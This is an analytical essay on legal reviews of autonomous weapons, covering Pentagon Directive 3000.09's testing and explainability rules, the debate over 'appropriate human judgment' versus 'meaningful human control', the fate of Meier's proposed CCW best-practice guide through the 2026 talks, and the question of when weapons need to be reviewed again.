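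The directive addresses deception in its testing requirements. In 2012 the Department of Defense required that weapons work against "adaptive adversaries", and in 2023 it narrowed this to adversaries who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers can have people try to fool the weapon and then correct the faults they find. This is worth doing, but a team's failure to fool the weapon in a month is weak evidence that an enemy with two years and a captured example would also fail.

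A system that keeps learning after testing creates a different problem. The tests measured an earlier version of the software, and the new version may have lost an ability that the old one had. Under both versions of the directive, the military must retest software after changes to make sure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". If a weapon altered itself in the field, there would be no obvious point at which to retest it. Locking the software before fielding would solve that problem, but the weapon could then not adapt without help.

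Even locked software needs updates, and the 2023 version of the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons requires a demonstration that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is sensible, but it conflicts with the idea of testing ten million times, because in the strict statistical sense testing has to start again with each new version. Automated tests can quickly show whether old faults have returned, but they are less likely to reveal a new kind of fault that the correction introduced.

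### Software that nobody can fully explain

Engineers normally draw on their understanding of how a weapon works as well as on test counts. If they know that sand jams a rifle's bolt, they can predict trouble in a desert before testing the rifle there. Such reasoning is harder with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that a computer has adjusted using examples. Its code contains no definition of a tank that engineers could check. The network might have learned to recognise tanks partly by the churned mud around them, and nobody would notice until it missed a tank on a paved road or mistook a tractor in a muddy field for a tank.

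The 2012 directive required controls that gave operators "traceable feedback on system status", which tells them what the weapon is doing but not why. In 2023 the Department of Defense went further and called for technology and data that are open to inspection and audit, and "explainable by relevant personnel". The scope of this requirement is unclear because it applies as "appropriate" to the possible consequences of a failure, and the directive does not define "explainable". The checklists for the two senior reviews do not list this requirement separately, but they require consistency with the department's ethical principles, one of which calls for an "appropriate understanding of the technology". Officials who were satisfied with a network's training data and test results could probably approve it even if its own engineers could not fully explain it.

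The safest course is to use such a weapon only in conditions close to those in which it was tested. The directive already tells commanders to use autonomous weapons in a manner consistent with their testing and approval. A lawyer who cannot find out why the software confuses tractors with tanks can still recommend against releasing the weapon over farmland. But tests will reveal that problem only if they include farmland, so the lawyer has good reason to see the test plan early.

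### Appropriate judgment or meaningful control

In both senior reviews, officials assess whether people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many governments and campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", which they usually apply to each individual attack. Meier's delegation in Geneva resisted that phrase because people influence what a weapon does when they design it, test it, train its crew and decide where to send it. A standard that covered only the moment of attack would leave out most of this influence.

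The delegation also held that no single standard could fit every weapon. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and the ship could be sunk if a person had to approve each shot. When a weapon searches a town for an hour, people have more time to intervene and more reason to. The term "judgment" also has an advantage over "control", because people can misjudge a target while fully controlling their weapons, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did when they shot down the Iranian airliner.

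Critics object that "appropriate" sets no minimum level of human judgment for an individual attack. The Department of Defense's 2023 glossary defines "operator", "failure" and "fielding", but not "appropriate levels of human judgment". Officials might decide that a single decision at launch was appropriate for some weapon, even if software then chose the targets for days. Good design and training would not show whether a person had considered the people the weapon attacked on the third day.

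The United States replies that other rules cover the individual attack. Whoever authorises, directs or operates the weapon must do so "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war, so a commander still has to judge distinction and proportionality. The weapon must also keep to the time and area its users intend, or else stop or request instructions. This answer is better than critics sometimes allow, but the limits depend on what the users intend. If a commander intends the weapon to roam a district for a week, it meets the requirement by doing so. Only the law of targeting would then restrict that use, and it sets no explicit limit on how long a person's judgment stays valid.

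"Meaningful human control" is not obviously clearer. In a paper in the same issue as Meier's article, Rebecca Crootof pointed out that the phrase was popular partly because nobody had settled what it required. One state might take it to mean that a person approves every action, another that a person can watch and veto, and a third that writing the original program is enough. Crootof argued that existing humanitarian law should set a minimum standard for all these interpretations, so that no state could use the phrase to excuse a weapon that the law would otherwise forbid.

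That argument helps Meier in one respect, since he too thought that existing law supplied the standard. It also exposes a weakness in his delegation's position, because the variety of weapons is a good reason to vary the level of human involvement but doesn't justify having no minimum. States could agree, for example, that before each release a person must set the type of target, the area and the time limit, using current information about civilians there. A ship's crew could meet that requirement when they switched on their defences, without approving every shot. Officials could still require much more human involvement for a weapon meant for use in a town.

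Governments' wording has since become more similar, but differences remain. According to *The Standard We Have Not Yet Chosen*, published on The Cove, an Australian Army website, 42 states called for meaningful human control in a joint statement in September 2025. Britain's defence ministry has combined the two ideas, promising meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO refers to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility.

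The Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft defense bill in June 2026 that would write the Pentagon's phrase into law. The bill would also require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If Congress passed it, a future defense secretary could not drop the standard by revising a directive. The Pentagon would still have to decide what "appropriate" means for each weapon.

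## How the article was cited and what became of its proposal

A search found Meier's article cited only once, in the footnote where Duncan Hollis used it, without criticism, to support the duty to review new weapons. That is weak evidence of influence, since someone introducing a set of papers would normally cite them all. The search may well have missed other citations, because many law journals are hard to search from outside.

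A citation count for the article also has to exclude citations of Meier's 2017 and 2018 book chapters. Meier (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, has almost the same title as the article, so a shortened footnote could refer to either. The 2018 chapter's abstract concerns the dispute over banning these weapons, not how to review them.

The proposal for a shared guide to weapons reviews is easier to trace because Meier made it publicly on behalf of the US government, and other governments responded.

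### From a finished guide to an interim step

Meier first raised the idea in Geneva on 13 November 2014, in *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (Meier, 2014). He told the members of the CCW that it was too early to decide where their talks on autonomous weapons should lead, but that they could meanwhile discuss how states evaluate new weapons and draw up a set of best practices. He said the United States could support extra meeting time in 2015 to work on a document if members might agree on it in time for the treaty's 2016 Review Conference.

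In the same speech, Meier said that the United States had long supported a legally binding protocol on mines other than anti-personnel mines, and still preferred one. But he wanted something looser for autonomous weapons, arguing that states were only beginning to understand the technology.

By April 2016 there was still no guide. Meier now asked the Review Conference, due that December, only to "begin work" on a document that would not be legally binding. He called this an interim step while states continued to discuss what autonomous weapons were. The guide would help states conduct thorough reviews and make them more consistent across countries.

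Two days later, delegates spent a morning on weapons reviews, and the US delegation repeated the proposal. Wareham's (2016) *Report on Activities*, written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, gives the fullest account. The Netherlands also suggested a guide to best practices, but wanted it to include meaningful human control, the standard that Meier's delegation was resisting.

Other delegations doubted that reviews could do what their supporters hoped. China saw some value in them but called them "unilateral self-discipline mechanisms" and pointed to their deficiencies. Brazil agreed, and thought that Additional Protocol I seemed to have been written for human actions, which made its relevance to machines uncertain. Zambia wanted a ban to remain an option because it considered reviews insufficient. India asked the reviewing states how many times they had rejected a weapon, and at what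 stage, but Wareham records no answer. That was probably the most useful question of the morning, since a guide to best practice should rest on some evidence that the practice works.

The delegates ended the week by recommending that the Review Conference consider setting up a formal group of governmental experts. India agreed to "live with" a mention of weapons reviews in the recommendations if it included the words "in the context of LAWS", and the others accepted the change. Meier had wanted a guide to weapons reviews that would apply to any weapon using advanced technology. Wareham's summary lists many subjects for the proposed group, including a working definition, ethics, arms races and the spread of weapons to armed groups, but it does not list such a guide.

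### Why campaigners thought a guide was not enough

The campaign group Article 36 gave delegates a briefing paper that week on the limits of national reviews. The group welcomed better reviews and more openness about them, but objected that only a state thinking of acquiring an autonomous weapon would review it. Other states would have no say and might never learn of the review. Best practices would not change this, because nobody would have to follow them.

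The group also argued that reviewers had no agreed standard to apply. International law contained no clear rule on how much human control a weapon needs, so two careful reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon. Disagreement is more likely because only some states consider human rights law in their reviews. An early approval might then set a precedent, even though no government had considered how the weapons would affect warfare as a whole.

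A reviewer examines one weapon at a time, often after officials have decided they want it. The campaigners thought these reviews were the wrong place to settle whether machines should choose human targets at all, especially as the known review teams consisted largely of lawyers. In their *Opening statement on autonomous weapons to CCW expert meeting, April 2016* (2016), they also argued that states had created the CCW partly because they expected national reviews to prevent only some problems and wanted a forum where they could ban or restrict weapons together.

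The ICRC took a position between the two. According to the briefing paper, the ICRC welcomed the attention to reviews but said states could not rely on reviews alone to settle the "fundamental questions" about the human role in using force. It also suggested that states share what they had learned from reviewing existing weapons with autonomous functions. The campaigners noticed that governments calling for openness mostly offered to describe their procedures, and seldom what they had approved or refused.

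Meier's opening statement is the closest thing to an American reply to the paper, though he was not answering it directly. He said that a guide "would not endorse the development of LAWS" and that the wider talks would continue alongside it. This addresses the fear that discussing reviews would make the weapons seem inevitable, but not the lack of an agreed standard. A guide could tell a reviewer to find out how long a munition will search a city without supervision, but unless states had agreed on a limit, one reviewer could accept an hour and another a week.

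The campaigners also warned that work on a guide would divert effort from a treaty. They had some reason to worry, because the three expert meetings between 2014 and 2016 totaled only 14 days. But their own proposal was far more ambitious, and several of the states most likely to build the weapons opposed a ban or would not say what they wanted. Those states might have accepted only a modest guide.

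By September the two sides were closer than their Geneva papers suggest. Richard Moyes of Article 36 proposed at Sanremo, according to the proceedings published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, an international standard requiring enough human judgment and control for users to comply with the law. States would have to review new weapons against that standard, with the help of guidance that "wouldn't necessarily need to be" binding. Meier's guide would fit easily into this plan, but the United States was not offering the standard that the guide would help reviewers apply.

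### Guiding principles and the 2020 list

The Review Conference met from 12 to 16 December 2016, according to SIPRI, and a formal group of governmental experts then took over the talks. The question of a guide evidently remained open, because four years later the United States was still asking the group to compile good practices.

By then the experts had drawn up a set of guiding principles, which the treaty's members endorsed in 2019. The U.S. Delegation's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a statement delivered that September, describes principle (e), which concerns legal reviews of weapons, as reaffirming the importance of "a robust practice" of such reviews. Human Rights Watch (2019) had criticised an earlier list of the principles because it mentioned possible policy measures without containing any, and did not indicate that a binding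 treaty, which most states present had called for, was even a potential goal.

The American delegation wanted to fill in the principles instead of replacing them with a treaty. For principle (e) it proposed a list of good practices, and highlighted these:

- Developers should consult legal advisers regularly, so that lawyers can identify problems early and look more closely where necessary.
- Lawyers should check weapons under modification for legal problems, and review significantly different plans for using existing weapons.
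- The review should include advice on reducing the likelihood of harm to civilians.
- Reviewers should understand a weapon's probable effects in different settings, on the basis of realistic tests.

Much of this matches what Meier had told the Sanremo audience in 2016. The delegation went further than his guide in one suggestion. It wanted the experts to recommend that states share good practices "or legal reviews of particular weapons where appropriate", subject to national security and commercial secrecy. This would have partly met Article 36's complaint that states shared procedures and not results. But the exceptions are wide enough that a government could accept the recommendation and never publish a review.

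The same statement gives a fuller reason for avoiding a treaty than Meier gave in 2016. The delegation thought that humanitarian law already provided a robust framework, and it did not want to write down conclusions that new technology would soon make obsolete. This is a good argument against technical rules, such as a required type of sensor, but it is much less convincing against a rule about what a person must decide before an attack, because such a rule need not depend on the technology.

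### The agreement of November 2026

The experts later moved from principles to a draft. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, sets out provisional wording for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Delegates could therefore negotiate the contents before deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty or a guide. No part of the draft counted as agreed until the whole text was agreed. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a later version dated 5 June 2026.

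On 4 September the group adopted a report on its sessions since 2024, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch complains that the report understates the progress made, but calls it a sufficient foundation for negotiating a binding instrument. Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed that the next Review Conference open such negotiations in November.

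On 21 November, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit themselves to binding rules, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. The accord could be legally binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. According to ABC News, activists accused military powers such as Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

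If the activists are right, the United States has remained reluctant to accept binding rules on these weapons through several changes of government since Meier's 2016 statement. There is no sign that states ever agreed on the separate guide Meier wanted by 2016. The 2028 accord might include something similar if it turns out to be nonbinding, but the long delay counts against the idea that a nonbinding guide would be a quick first step. States that wanted a treaty had little reason to work on a substitute, and the rest could already describe their own reviews whenever they liked.

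### When a review must be repeated

A weapon can change a lot after its first review, and so can what people know about it. Moyes complained that reviews miss the harm weapons cause in use. As an example, he told the Sanremo audience about a government that had assured its parliament it had carefully weighed the military value of cluster munitions against the risk to civilians. When someone asked for its data on civilian harm in places where it had used them, the government had not collected any.

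Meier disagreed "a little bit". He said that American lawyers must review a weapon again whenever a modification "changes the function of an existing system". They also compare new weapons with approved ones, which gives them a pattern of use to consider. He mentioned newer cluster munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves to cause less harm than older types did.

Meier and Moyes could both be right, because they gave different reasons to repeat a review. Meier's reason was a change to the weapon, whereas Moyes was worried about evidence of harm accumulating when the weapon stays the same. The newer cluster munitions suggest that such evidence does reach the people who design replacements, but nothing Meier said would require a lawyer to review the old ones again.

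Meier returned to the subject in *Unleashing Drone Dominance* (2025), an essay for the Lieber Institute's blog Articles of War. He asks the Pentagon for a proper procedure for reviewing modified weapons, since soldiers now fit drones with new munitions and use them against new kinds of target. He also mentions changes outside the weapon, such as a new treaty obligation. He is not quite consistent about how strict the procedure should be. He first writes that a modification means a new review "must be conducted", but then says that not every change requires one and that after a significant change the reviewer "should consider" it. The second version is more practical, though someone must still decide which changes are significant.

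| Reason to look at a weapon again | Who gives it |
|---|---|
| A modification changes the weapon's function | Meier, 2016 |
| Any modification, to check whether it raises legal issues | U.S. Delegation, 2020 |
| A plan to use the weapon in a significantly different way | U.S. Delegation, 2020 |
| A new treaty obligation or a change of policy | Meier, 2025 |
| New evidence after the weapon enters service | The ICRC, as reported by Article 36 |

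For autonomous weapons, the test Meier gave at Sanremo seems too narrow. Suppose engineers retrain the software of a munition that hunts tanks. Its function is the same, but it may now mistake tractors for tanks more often. The American practice of 2020 handles this better, because a lawyer would at least ask whether the update raised a legal issue. A full review would not always be necessary. If testers found that the error rate had not risen where the military planned to use the munition, the lawyer could just record this.

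Evidence from use should also prompt a new review. If crews report that the munition keeps attacking tractors, the case for a new review is just as strong even if the software hasn't changed. The organisation Article 36 cited regulators of medicines, pesticides and nuclear power as possible models, and recommended procedures that would trigger another review when new evidence of harm appears.

### Lawyers nearer the front

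In 2025 Meier also made a more radical request, that the Pentagon delegate reviews to judge advocates at the tactical and operational level, closer to the fighting, with help from the people who now conduct the formal reviews. He writes that the existing process, in place since 1974, "has worked very well until now".

His reason for changing it is the speed at which militaries now buy and alter drones. Ukraine has used more than 300 models, many of them built from commercial parts for less than $1,000, and its soldiers keep altering them. In July 2025 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the American military to buy small drones quickly and in large numbers. Meier fears that if units choose and adapt their own drones, some weapons will reach the battlefield without any review. The best argument for his plan is that a local review would be better than none.

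The claim that the old process worked very well is harder to assess. Meier reviewed weapons for the Army for several years and may know of many problems that lawyers caught early, but in the essay he gives no examples of these, or of a case in which the central process was too slow. India's 2016 question about how often reviewers had rejected a weapon is still worth asking.

The plan also has to address Buchan's doubt that anyone reviewing AI-enabled weapons in the field would have the technical knowledge, or access to people who did. Meier's promise of help from the formal reviewers resolves only part of this problem, because those reviewers are lawyers too. They could keep decisions consistent across brigades, but a judge advocate with a new targeting program would also need engineers who understood it and testers who had tried it in similar terrain. Even a modest claim about the program's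 error rate could take hundreds of trials to support.

Who should do the review depends on what the soldiers have changed. If they replace one approved grenade with another on a drone that a pilot steers by camera, a lawyer nearby can find out what the grenade does to people and whether it lands where the pilot aims. A few test drops and a call to the Pentagon might be enough. If they install software that picks the targets, the lawyer cannot learn much by looking at the drone. That review should stay with a central team that has access to the test data, even if the unit has to wait.

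Meier does not draw this line in the essay, which is mainly about small drones, not autonomy. Nor does he mention Directive 3000.09, under which many drones that select their own targets would need approval from senior officials whatever a brigade's lawyer concluded. Another difficulty is that the American list of 2020 includes an instruction to users to refrain from "unauthorized uses or modifications". Under Meier's plan, someone would have to decide in advance which modifications a local lawyer could authorise, and write the criteria down. A short guide to good practice, much like the one he had asked governments for in 2014, would probably be more useful to a captain doing a first weapons review than to the Pentagon lawyers who do them regularly.
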